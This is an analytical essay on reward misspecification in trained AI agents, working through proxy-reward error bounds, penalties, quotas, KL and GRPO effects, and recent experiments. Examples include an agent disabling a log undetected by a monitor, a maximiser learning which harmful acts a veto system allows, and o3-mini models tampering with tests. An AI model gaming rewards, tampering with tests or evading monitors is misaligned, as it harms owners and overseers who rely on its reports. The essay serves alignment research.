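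Critics might also call such an agent irrational. Barrington imagines a man aiming a revolver at a woman, with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is up, firing kills her but saves many others. If it isn't, firing only frightens her. Suppose his duty not to kill permits a 1% risk. He should then fire if he doesn't know whether the chamber is loaded, but refuse if he knows, whether it is loaded or empty. No agent that maximises expected value would choose like this. Barrington replies that an agent with duties doesn't judge acts only by their outcomes, so it can miss the best outcome without failing by its own standards.

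Designers would have to train such an agent differently. If a painkiller has a 50% chance of killing the patient, they should punish the agent for prescribing it even when the patient recovers, because the risk was unacceptable. Alternatively, they could build a maximiser that acts only through a second system, which vetoes options that are too risky. Barrington expects the maximiser to learn not to propose acts that the second system will veto. But it could also learn, by the same process, which harmful acts the second system lets through.

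### Recognising what to limit

Bans and quotas, like penalties, depend on recognising the harmful option. If a monitoring program catches 90% of unlogged hours at random, an agent with a quota of 30 can take about 33 hours of X, and the owner loses about 167. If the agent can disable the log in a way the program never detects, it can do so for all 100 hours, and the owner loses 3,500. Barrington warns of another loophole, in which an AI forbidden to kill could make people so miserable that they kill themselves.

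Designers can reduce this problem by listing what the agent may do instead of what it may not. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer chooses a set of permitted activities and excludes everything else. An agent that may only rewrite queries can't disable the log in a way nobody anticipated, unless a rewritten query can do it. But it also can't use harmless methods that nobody anticipated, such as adding a cache.

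Limits can also interfere with training. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent in a simulated arena was required never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The multiplier on this requirement kept rising until the agent's performance collapsed, but bounding the multipliers prevented this. When the agent had to meet several achievable requirements at once, it met them all but failed completely at its main task. Its results improved when the designers made success at the task one of the constraints.

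A network that respects a limit in training may still break it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues point out that penalties have the same weakness, but that doesn't make the limit safer. Setting a limit on each case may help with the worst violations. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) trained a network to classify handwritten digits while reconstructing each image to a required accuracy. Fewer images had very large errors with a limit on each image than with a fixed penalty.

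Finally, a quota also has a sharp boundary. At the thirty-first hour of X the agent would gain 0.02 and the owner would lose 50, so the agent uses its whole allowance and any overrun is harmful. The designers can leave slack by setting the limit at 25 hours instead of 30. This lowers the agent's reward by only 0.10, because X and H are nearly tied. If X were ahead by 3.00 an hour, the same slack would lower it by 15.

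## Does a small reward error really cause a large loss?

With a penalty of 0.03 in place, a new error of 0.02 in favour of X is enough to make the latency agent switch off the log again. But that error can't explain a loss of 50 by itself. If the proxy reward were wrong by no more than 0.02 for any option, the agent's choice could lose at most 0.04.

### The most that a small error can lose

Suppose the true reward r and the proxy reward r̂ differ by at most ε for every option. Let A be the option with the highest true reward and B the option with the highest proxy reward, which an agent maximising r̂ takes.

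1. r(A) ≤ r̂(A) + ε, because the proxy underrates A by at most ε.
2. r̂(A) ≤ r̂(B), because B has the highest proxy reward.
3. r̂(B) ≤ r(B) + ε, because the proxy overrates B by at most ε.

Together these give r(A) ≤ r(B) + 2ε. An agent that takes B instead of A therefore loses at most 2ε of true reward.

A small reward error can change an agent's choice between two options only if their true rewards are close, so the agent loses little by choosing the worse one. Suppose the agent can rewrite a query, with a true reward of 10.00, or add a cache, with a true reward of 9.97, and the proxy reward for each may be off by up to 0.02. If the proxy rewards were 9.98 for the query and 9.99 for the cache, the agent would add the cache and lose 0.03. But if the cache's true reward were 9.95, no error of this size could make the agent choose it.

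H and X have very different true rewards. X's is −39.98, so taking it instead of H loses 49.98. By the bound, 2ε must be at least 49.98, so the proxy is wrong by at least 24.99 for one of the two options. It is exactly right about H and overrates X by 50.

Rearranging the definition of reward error gives the loss exactly. When the agent takes X,

true reward lost = (error for X − error for H) − X's lead in proxy reward.

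X's lead can't be negative if the agent takes it, so the loss can never be larger than the difference between the two errors.

| Proxy reward | Error for X | X's lead over H | Choice | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.00 | 0.02 | X | 49.98 |
| Penalty of 0.03 | 49.97 | −0.01 | H | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.03, new error of 0.02 | 49.99 | 0.01 | X | 49.98 |
| Log counted in full, new error of 0.02 | 0.02 | −49.96 | H | 0 |

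The last two rows both contain the new error of 0.02, but it does damage only where the proxy was already wrong by 49.97. The options look nearly tied only because the proxy leaves out the log. So the near-tie exposes a large error the designers had already made, rather than making a small error cause a large loss.

Omitting one thing from a reward can be a large error even when it looks minor. If designers list 19 of the 20 things they care about, the size of the error depends on how far the twentieth can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under a condition on the environment, if a proxy omits any attribute that can fall low enough, optimising the proxy will eventually push people's utility below any chosen level. The condition is roughly that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while people's utility stays above a given level.

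In their content recommender example, people's utility is the sum of four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100. The best allocation sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero and the proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality, the agent raises these two to 7.07 each and lets diversity and well-being fall to zero, which gives people 14.14. The proxy leaves out 10 units of utility in the best allocation and none in the agent's, so its errors on the two allocations differ by 10. Subtracting the agent's gain in proxy reward, 4.14, gives the loss of 5.86.

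### Small for every option, or only on average?

The bound applies only if the error is small for every option the agent could take. Designers usually know the error only for the options they have examined. If a proxy scores 999 options perfectly and overrates one by 50, its average error is only 0.05, but a maximiser will take the overrated option whenever the error gives it the highest score.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) examines this difference in best-of-N sampling, where a language model produces N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The paper measures the reward model's mistakes by a tilted average of the squared error, which gives large errors more weight as a parameter β increases. As β goes to infinity, only the largest error counts. An ordinary average can therefore be small even when the reward model makes one large error that a strict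 maximiser would find.

Errors can also be confined to very few places. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an experiment that added a bonus to three transitions (each a single action in a single situation) in an otherwise correct reward function. The researchers chose the transitions from those that a poor policy visits most, and set the bonus high enough to make a poor policy optimal under the altered reward. They did this three times, and the resulting optimal policies ranked at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of all policies by true return. These results don't contradict the bound, because the experiment did not require the bonus to be small.

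The bound also becomes useless if ε is too large. If every reward lies between −50 and 20, the proxy can't be wrong by more than 70. The bound then guarantees only that the agent loses no more than 140, when the most it could lose is 70. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the error always has some limit when rewards are bounded, but that the limit helps only if it is informative for the policies under consideration. The paper lets the limit depend on how far a policy is from the one the optimiser started with. Policies further away may have larger errors, but the optimiser may be unable to reach the ones with larger errors.

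Removing the agent's permission to change log settings has this effect, because the designers can then leave X out when they calculate ε. If the proxy is accurate to within 0.02 for everything the agent can still do, the agent can lose at most 0.04 compared with the best of those options.

### The case for blaming the small error

The two mistakes are the tipping error, which is the last small change that puts X ahead, and the omitted harm, which is the loss of 50 that the proxy doesn't count.

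Someone worried about small errors can accept the whole proof and still defend the original claim. The designers never set out to build a proxy that was accurate about everything. The omission of the harm is fixed, perhaps because no one knows how to measure it, and the designers keep the system safe by adjusting the small terms they can see. The tipping error then determines whether the owner loses 50 or nothing. It causes the loss in the ordinary sense that the log would have stayed on without it.

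The tipping error also determines when the loss happens. Suppose the penalty is 0.03 and the response-time measurements drift in favour of X by 0.003 a month. After three months H is still ahead by 0.001. In the fourth month X moves ahead by 0.002 and logging stops. The proxy has left out the log from the start, but an engineer who looks for what changed will find only the latest drift of 0.003, and undoing that drift will restore logging.

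This reply seems right about what designers should watch. If they can measure response times to within 0.005 but can't say whether a lost log is worth 5 or 500, watching the small terms may be the best they can do in the short run. Xu also takes both mistakes seriously, and traces failures in language models to incomplete or noisy rewards as well as to ties between actions.

But correcting the designers' mistake would protect the log much more than undoing the drift. Undoing the last month's drift leaves H ahead by only 0.001, so the next drift will turn the logs off again. If the designers had counted the log in full, X could win only with a further error of more than 49.98. Their figure for the loss wouldn't need to be accurate, since counting it as 5 instead of 50 would still protect the log against any further error below 4.98.

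A penalty on X partly corrects the omission. With a penalty of p, the remaining error for X is 50 − p and the margin is p − 0.02, so each point of penalty removes one point of error and adds one point of margin. A penalty of 0.03 corrects only 0.06% of the omission, but that is enough to change the agent's choice.

Designers can also correct the proxy as they learn more. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, updating the proxy at regular intervals in response to the current state of the world can produce value for people even when optimising one fixed proxy forever is certain to harm them. This supports the defender's view that adjustments can work, but the designer has to see what is happening to the attributes the current proxy ignores. An owner who discovers the missing log only when an investigator asks for it can't correct the proxy in time.

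### Errors that add up over time

When the agent collects reward over many steps, errors that are small at each step can add up to a large one.

Suppose the proxy and the true reward differ by at most ε for every action in every situation. As with the action values earlier, a policy's total reward can then be wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Counting each policy as one option and putting this in place of ε in the 2ε proof shows that the policy that is best under the proxy loses at most

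2ε/(1 − γ)

of true reward. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same bound for an agent that has learned the best policy for one task and then uses it on another with slightly different rewards. The proxy takes the place of the old task and the true reward that of the new one.

| Discount factor γ | Most that an error of 0.001 per step can lose | Smallest error per step that could lose 49.98 |
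|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single decision) | 0.002 | 24.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 2.499 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.2499 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 0.02499 |
| 0.9999 | 20 | 0.002499 |

At a high enough discount factor, a small reward error can cause a large loss even when the designers omit nothing. Suppose they count the log in full, so X is worth −39.98 to the agent, but errors in the response-time measurements add 0.006 to its reward at every step while the log is off. At γ = 0.9999, these errors add 0.006 × 10,000 = 60 to the value of X, raising it to 20.02. The agent then switches off the log and the owner loses 50, although no single reward is wrong by more than 0.006.

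The error has to keep favouring X for about 17,900 steps before the extra reward outweighs the loss of the log, and someone might notice the pattern sooner.

The average loss per step is also small. Multiplying the bound by 1 − γ turns the discounted total into a weighted average per step, which falls by at most 2ε whatever the discount factor. If the harm is slightly worse results at every step, the agent therefore still performs nearly as well as it could. Accumulation is more dangerous when many tiny imaginary gains outweigh one large real loss, as with the log.

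The worst case may also be uncommon. In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019), agents collected four types of object in a simulated room, with a separate reward for each type. The researchers gave some agents a reward description that could represent only tasks in which the third and fourth types were worth the same, then tested them on tasks in which those types had different rewards. This hurt performance in some cases but generally had no strong effect. The paper describes the decline as smooth and consistent with its bound. But the worst mistakes an agent could make were picking up the wrong objects or missing the right ones, so the experiment is weak evidence about rare and severe harms.

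### Treating means as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs an example in which a seemingly slight error leads to the worst possible result. The error comes from confusing what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste, or she may dislike it and want to be healthy. If she dislikes it, an assistant that assumes she likes the taste will serve her more vegetables when she would prefer a healthier ice cream.

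Their environment has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability q at each step.
- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal goal has a large reward, M. The agent can't stay, and goes back to the common state.

The agent should maximise its average reward per step. Suppose q is 0.01 and M is 1,000. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 999 every 102 steps, or 9.79 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst possible average is −1, which the agent gets by staying at the instrumental goal forever.

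Now suppose the proxy scores the instrumental goal at 50 and gets the other two states right. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal collects 50 per step, while one that keeps moving collects 1,050 every 102 steps, or about 10.3 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1 per step. Any score above 9.90 for the instrumental goal has the same effect.

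Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion by comparing a state's reward with its value, which is how much the agent can expect to earn from there on, over and above the average. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because the terminal goal is only one step away. With the numbers above, its value is 979 higher than the common state's. The proxy is a blend,

r̂ = (1 − β)·r + β·V,

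where V is the value and β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of confusion (rescaling the proxy or adding a constant makes no difference). At β = 0.02, the instrumental goal scores about 18.6 relative to the common state, which is more than enough to make the agent stay.

Marklund and colleagues prove that however small β is, the agent will stay at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and q is small enough. Their proof assumes q < β/3 and M > 9/β², which for β = 0.02 means q below 0.0067 and M above 22,500. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since with q at 0.01 and M at 1,000, any β above about 0.011 makes the agent stay.

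This result doesn't contradict the 2ε bound. The proxy has to raise the score of the instrumental goal from −1 to more than 9.90, an error of at least 10.90, and the agent loses 10.79 per step, or about 10,800 over 1,000 steps. The error is larger than the 9.79 per step that the best policy earns. It looks small next to the 1,000 available at the terminal goal, but the agent can collect the mistaken credit at every step and the 1,000 only once in about 102 steps.

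The example requires an environment where high-reward states are hard to visit often and the agent can visit some states with high value but low reward as often as it likes. If the agent could leave the common state half the time instead of once in 100 tries, the instrumental goal's proxy score would have to exceed 333 before the agent stayed there. The agent can collect the credit repeatedly only because it can stay at the instrumental goal.

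The confusion may also be large in practice. Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices between short sequences of behaviour. People tend to choose the sequence that leads somewhere better, but common training methods assume that they choose the one with more immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that in a simple version of this setting, with unlimited data and choices between single steps, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. This is complete confusion (β = 1), and the learned reward overrates the instrumental goal by about 980 relative to the common state. With longer sequences, the learned reward is a mixture of the true reward and the value.

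Marklund and colleagues point to an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb a ladder to get a key and complete the level, which ends the game. The trained agent stayed on the top rung of the ladder, collecting learned reward for being close to the key. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. It earns credit whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, but earns none once the patient is cured and leaves. The therapist may therefore repeat the one-minute exercise forever instead of building up to longer ones.

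Their theorem covers only the three-state environment, and they expect their definition of confusion to be too strict for real systems. They leave a more general theorem to future work.

Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how designers can reward progress without changing which policies are best. The agent receives a bonus for moving to a more promising state and loses the same amount when it leaves. In the three-state environment, the agent would get 50 for arriving at the instrumental goal, nothing for staying, and −50 for moving on. These rewards cancel over each trip, so they don't change either policy's long-run average, and the agent that keeps moving is still ahead by 9.79 to −1.

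## Do trained models, which are not exact maximisers, switch in the same way?

So far the agent has always taken the option with the higher reward, even when the difference was only 0.001. Trained models are usually less consistent. A language model samples each token from a probability distribution, so it may rewrite the query for one service and switch off the log for the next, even though the rewards are the same.

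The softmax rule is a common way to model such an agent. It makes the probability of each option proportional to e^(reward/T), where T is the temperature. With two options and a margin of m in favour of H, the probability of X is

P(X) = 1/(1 + e^(m/T)).

At a tie, the agent takes each option half the time. As T approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser. The penalty of 0.03 puts H ahead by 0.01, and a new error of 0.02 then puts X ahead by 0.01.

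| Temperature | Share of X with H ahead by 0.01 | Share of X with X ahead by 0.01 | Owner's average loss before and after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 and 50 |
| 0.001 | 0.0045% | 99.9955% | 0.002 and 49.998 |
| 0.01 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 13.4 and 36.6 |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 23.8 and 26.2 |

At a temperature of 0.001, the agent is practically a maximiser. At 0.1, it chooses almost at random, so the owner loses 23.8 per decision even without the error, and the error adds only 2.5. Smoothing the agent's choices removes the jump, but it causes some harm on the side of the switch where an exact maximiser would cause none.

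Designers can still make X rare. To hold it to a rate of q, they need a margin of

T · ln((1 − q)/q).

For a model to choose the penalised option in only one decision in 1,000, the penalty must exceed the reward gap of 0.02 by 6.9 times the temperature. The required penalty is 0.027 at a temperature of 0.001, 0.089 at 0.01 and 0.71 at 0.1. Each further tenfold reduction in the rate adds 2.3 times the temperature to the penalty, and no finite penalty brings the rate to zero.

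The number of harmful options also matters more than it does for a maximiser. Suppose there are ten ways of disabling the log, each worth 0.01 less than H. A maximiser takes H every time, but at a temperature of 0.01 the agent disables the log 79% of the time.

Developers can bring the jump back by deploying a model so that it always outputs the most likely token. Suppose the choice between H and X comes down to one token. If training leaves the probability of X at 52.5% instead of 47.5%, the deployed model always chooses X instead of never choosing it.

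### How much stability costs

Designers can produce softmax behaviour on purpose by adding an entropy bonus, which pays the agent for spreading its probability over several options. Xu proves a limit on how far the resulting policy can move. If every reward changes by at most δ, the probability of any action changes by at most

δ/(2T(1 − γ)).

The action values change by at most δ/(1 − γ), much as they do for a maximiser. Under the softmax rule, a change of ε in the action values then changes any action's probability by at most ε/(2T).

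For a single decision at a temperature of 0.01, an error of 0.001 can therefore change the share of X by at most 5 percentage points. The change nearly reaches this limit at a tie, where an error that adds 0.001 to X and takes 0.001 from H raises the share of X from 50% to about 55%.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit becomes 500 percentage points, which rules nothing out. The temperature must be 1 to bring the limit back to 5 points. But at that temperature, a lead of 0.01 for H lowers the share of X only from 50% to 49.75%, so the penalty that made a maximiser switch has almost no effect.

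Xu derives the limit for a model trained with several reward models at once, assuming that the model combines their scores in fixed proportions. Xu also acknowledges that an agent with a softmax policy gives up some reward and may give real probability to flawed or fabricated content, such as X, whose value is close to the best.

### The base model's head start

The KL penalty described earlier, with its coefficient β, also smooths the switch. According to *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), this penalty differs from an entropy bonus only by a term for the base model's preferences, which makes no difference if the base model favours no option. In general, the best policy takes the two options in the ratio

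P(X)/P(H) = (a(X)/a(H)) · e^(−m/β),

where a(X) and a(H) are the base model's probabilities. β plays the part of the temperature, but the starting odds now count too. At β = 0.01, for example:

| Base model's share of X | Share of X with H ahead by 0.01 | Share of X with X ahead by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.00004% | 0.0003% |
| 25% | 10.9% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 99% | 97.3% | 99.6% |

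The base model's probabilities act like a reward bonus of β · ln(a(H)/a(X)) for H. If the base model takes X 99% of the time, H starts 0.046 behind, and a margin of 0.01 in its favour is far too small to make it the more likely option. If the base model takes X once in a million attempts, H starts 0.138 ahead, and an error of 0.02 in favour of X hardly matters.

This protection weakens as β falls. At β = 0.001, the head start shrinks from 0.138 to 0.014, so a lead of 0.02 for X raises its share from one in a million to 99.8%.

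*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that every action the base model could take keeps some probability under a KL penalty, and concludes that the model can't collapse onto a few outputs. But the theorem still holds if an action's probability falls to 0.2%, so it doesn't rule out a near-complete switch. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that in the common setting of weak regularisation and equal rewards, the distribution that training aims for tends to be concentrated already. Whether the KL penalty softens the switch therefore depends on the size of its coefficient, β, relative to the reward margin between the options.

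The smooth formula also assumes that the model can represent every mixture of outputs. If it can't, as Dymetman expects of real models, training is limited to the distributions that the model can represent, and the best of these can change abruptly. Suppose one version of a model has a success rate 0.01 higher than another's but is 5 units of KL divergence further from the base model. The more successful version is better only when β is below 0.002.

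Repeating the training weakens the smoothing as well. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) considers training in rounds, where each round starts from the model the last one produced, so the same reward difference shifts the model again each time. At β = 0.1, one round with a reward 0.01 higher for H than for X lowers the share of X from 50% to 47.5%. After 100 rounds the share is 0.0045%, the same as after one round at β = 0.001.

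A different kind of KL penalty gives a slower response. The usual one averages over the trained model's own outputs. The forward version averages over the base model's outputs, so it punishes the model more heavily for abandoning something the base model does. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that with the forward version, all options except the best one have a combined share of at most

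β · (1 − s)/Δ,

where s is the base model's share of the best option and Δ is that option's lead. Suppose the base model takes H 75% of the time, H leads by 0.01 and β is 0.001. The share of X is then 2.3%, just under the limit of 2.5%, compared with 0.0015% under the usual penalty.

The paper presents this result as a failure because, even with the forward penalty, one strategy can still take over when its lead is large compared with β. That would be good for the owner of the latency service if the strategy were H, but harmful if it were X.

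### How long a small difference takes to learn

These formulas describe where training ends if it runs long enough. A small difference in reward may not have much effect before then.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers training that simply raises expected reward. Under idealised conditions, the logarithm of the odds between two outcomes changes at a constant rate, which is proportional to the difference in their rewards. In suitable units of training time t,

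ln(P(H)/P(X)) = starting value + m · t.

Reducing X from 50% to 1% takes 4.6 units of time if H leads by 1.00, 460 if it leads by 0.01 and 4,600 if it leads by 0.001. The time is proportional to 1/m, where m is H's lead.

A short training run also smooths the switch, because stopping after a time t gives the same result as a KL penalty with β = 1/t. If training lasts 20 units of time, a reward lead of 1.00 for H makes X vanishingly rare, but a lead of 0.01 lowers X's share only from 50% to 45%.

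A designer who adds a small penalty and sees X fall to 45% might conclude that the penalty is too weak, even though further training would keep reducing X. A small reward error in favour of X would increase X just as slowly, which gives someone time to notice it.

The same paper argues that the pressure towards a few outcomes comes from maximising expected reward, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, which makes probabilities proportional to rewards. This preserves variety among good answers, but it would make penalties very weak. With rewards of 10.00 for H and 9.99 for X, the agent would take X almost half the time, and reducing X's probability to 1% would require a penalty of about 9.92.

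At an exact tie, the idealised formula leaves the odds unchanged. But *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives that under the GRPO training algorithm, the option with the highest initial probability eventually takes over from equally good alternatives. The model samples that option more often, so its score rises more. Training therefore favours H if the base model uses H in 75% of its successful attempts and X in 25%, and favours X if those shares are reversed.

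### When training magnifies the difference

GRPO also rescales the rewards. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

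| Rewards in a group of four | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.9 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.999 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

An answer that is worse by 0.001 gets the same advantage as one that fails completely, because the advantage is the difference in reward divided by the standard deviation, and both shrink together. An exact tie gives no signal, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) points out for groups in which every answer is correct.

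*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates the size of this effect for rewards of 0 and 1. When one answer in the group is correct, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages nearly three times as large in groups of eight and up to ten times as large in groups of 64 to 128. For the near-tie in the table, the factor is about 2,300.

Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This also limits the effect. With a constant of 0.0001, the advantages in the third row shrink by about a fifth, to 0.47 and −1.41. If the last reward is 0.99999 instead of 0.999, they shrink by about 96%.

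This rescaling can undo the smoothing from a KL penalty. Suppose every H answer earns 10.00, every X answer earns 9.99, and the model gives no other answers. The advantages in a group then depend on how many answers of each kind it contains and on which kind earns more, but not on the size of the gap. Apart from the effect of the small constant, training is the same whether H leads by 0.01 or by 5.00. If X takes the lead by any amount, training reverses direction at full strength. A stronger KL penalty makes the jump smaller by keeping the model closer to the base model on both sides of the switch, but it doesn't remove the jump.

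*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes the same point for groups of two, where normalisation keeps only the sign of the reward difference. The paper also tests the effect of normalisation when the reward includes a bonus for diversity. In groups of four, normalisation moved the predicted balance between two answers from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained model with nine billion parameters settled at 0.695. In groups of eight, the prediction moved from 0.792 to 0.713, and the trained model reached 0.717. These results support the paper's calculations, but they concern a bonus that depends on the other answers rather than a fixed penalty.

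The effect of a small penalty also depends on the other answers in the group. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0 and the penalty for X is 0.03. In a group with six H answers, one X answer and one failure, each H answer gets an advantage of 0.39 and the X answer gets 0.30, so the penalty makes little difference. With a seventh H answer in place of the failure, each H answer gets 0.38 and the X answer gets −2.65. A small penalty may therefore seem useless early in training but have a large effect once the model rarely fails.

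### Noise in a near-tie

Normalisation magnifies random errors too. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies recommendation systems whose rewards are estimated from a limited number of people's responses. If half of all people like an answer and the estimate comes from 100 responses, the typical error is 0.05. When rewards within a group differ by no more than this, normalisation still produces advantages of ordinary size, but their signs depend on which people happened to respond.

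Suppose the designers' penalty puts H ahead by 0.01 on average, but each reward also has an independent, normally distributed error of about 0.05. In a group of two with one answer of each kind, X then scores higher about 44% of the time. Those updates push towards X as strongly as the others push towards H. On average, training still moves towards H, but much more slowly than without the noise.

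*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports results from models trained with a reward model that learns from comparisons between pairs of answers and gives finely graded but noisy scores. Removing the division by the standard deviation improved both the quality and the diversity of the answers. It made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.

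Other versions of the algorithm treat near-ties differently. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with two of them. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO changes which groups contribute to training. Without the division, a reward difference of 0.001 stays small and takes a long time to learn. A rule that drops only groups with identical rewards would exclude exact ties but keep near-ties.

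*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* considers dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. If that standard deviation is 0.4, the answer that earned 0.999 in the table gets an advantage of −0.0019 rather than −1.73. So the choice of normalisation can matter more than the size of a small penalty.

### Experiments with small changes

Trained agents can switch suddenly even when the reward stays the same. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn a value for each action and favour the highest, for example in Atari games. A few training updates were enough to change the highest-valued action in a large fraction of situations. Schaul and colleagues think the most likely cause is noisy updates to the neural networks, and they suggest that the switching may help agents explore.

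By contrast, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) suggests that the switching may make learning unstable, and presents an addition to existing algorithms that reduces the switching. Both papers show that when an agent picks the action with the highest learned value, changes in those values can change which action it picks. They provide less evidence about language models, which developers usually train by adjusting the probabilities of answers directly.

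Xu trained two versions of a language model with 72 billion parameters, based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The training used safety prompts, human-values prompts and general prompts, with a separate reward model for each kind. Both versions used the same data in the same proportions, but Xu slightly modified the safety reward model for one of them. Xu reports "significant and widespread performance shifts" on tests of safety and human values.

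The experiment is weak evidence for a jump at a near-tie. Xu doesn't report how much the two safety reward models' scores differed, so readers can't tell whether the change in reward was small. Xu gives the test results only in a chart and reports no repeated runs with different random seeds. The differences in results could therefore partly reflect chance, and Xu notes elsewhere that noise in training makes results vary from run to run. Xu does say that two software frameworks gave similar training curves and final performance, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation.

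The training also normalised rewards within groups of eight, with a KL coefficient of only 0.001. These settings could have magnified a small change in the reward model even if the best policy did not jump. Xu also removed about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data and again found a large difference, but this comparison changed the data rather than the reward. Xu acknowledges that the theory lacks systematic empirical validation.

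The other experiments Xu reviews involve larger changes or more gradual responses. Aggarwal and Welleck's study shows that a length penalty can steer a model, but the penalty isn't tiny when the model misses the target length by a lot, and the study doesn't show that the model switches abruptly at a near-tie.

In another case, developers trained OpenAI's o3-mini models on programming tasks with a grader that checked only whether the tests passed. The models learned to tamper with the tests, and the rate of attempted cheating reached nearly 80%. With a grader that penalised tampering, they learned not to cheat. However, the difference between these graders is larger than a small reward error.

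Fu and colleagues trained four language models to reason, rewarding correct answers equally whether or not they followed instructions about format or length. For a model with seven billion parameters, the share of correct answers rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of answers that met every instruction fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. In the other three models, that second share fell by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points. Leaving instruction-following out of the reward made it less common in these models but didn't eliminate it.

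### A test on both sides of a tie

Rad and colleagues come closest to testing whether trained models switch in the same way. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 Python problems with a deliberately unreliable checker, which gives a reward of 1 to some of the correct answers and some of the incorrect ones. J is the share of correct answers rewarded minus the share of incorrect answers rewarded, which is also the difference in their expected reward. When J is zero, correct and incorrect answers have the same expected reward, and when J is negative, incorrect answers have a higher one.

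The base model solved about 12.8% of the test problems at the first attempt. After training, the averages over five runs were:

| J | Incorrect answers that pass | Correct answers that fail | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The result reverses when J changes sign, as the theory predicts. With p for the share of incorrect answers, σ for the standard deviation of the rewards and η for the learning rate, Rad and colleagues derive that in a simplified model p changes at the rate

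−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)².

The sign of J determines the direction and its size affects the speed. According to the theory, a weak checker leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect one, as long as J is positive. But the runs lasted only 1,410 steps, and those with J = 0.3 ended well below the accuracy reached with a perfect checker. They might have reached it with more steps, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

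The experiment also tested few values near the tie. Apart from zero, the closest values in the reported results are −0.1 and 0.3, which are large on a reward scale from 0 to 1. If the penalty of 0.03 were on this scale, more than a dozen steps of that size would fit between the experiment's lowest value and 0.3.

The fall at J = −0.1 is also larger than the theory suggests. By the formula, training at J = −0.1 should change p at most about a tenth as fast as training at J = 1.0. Yet it removed almost all the correct answers in the same number of steps that a perfect checker took to add eight percentage points. Some problems may be too hard for the model, which would limit the possible gain but not the loss. Rad and colleagues also mention that their software gives no reward to answers over the length limit, which may have lowered the real value of J.

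Their near-tie also differs from the one between H and X because each answer gets either 0 or 1 at random, so rewards within a group can differ widely even when the averages are almost equal. At J = 0, the standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing by it doesn't make a small J large, so learning slows down near the tie. If H always earned 10.00 and X always earned 9.99, the standard deviation would shrink with the difference, and learning wouldn't slow down in this way.

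Rad and colleagues predict that a KL penalty would remove the jump at J = 0. The share of incorrect answers would settle between 0 and 1, at the base model's level if J is zero and above or below it otherwise. This is plausible for noisy rewards like theirs, because the standard deviation stays well above zero when J = 0. They didn't test the prediction, since they set the KL coefficient to zero in every run.

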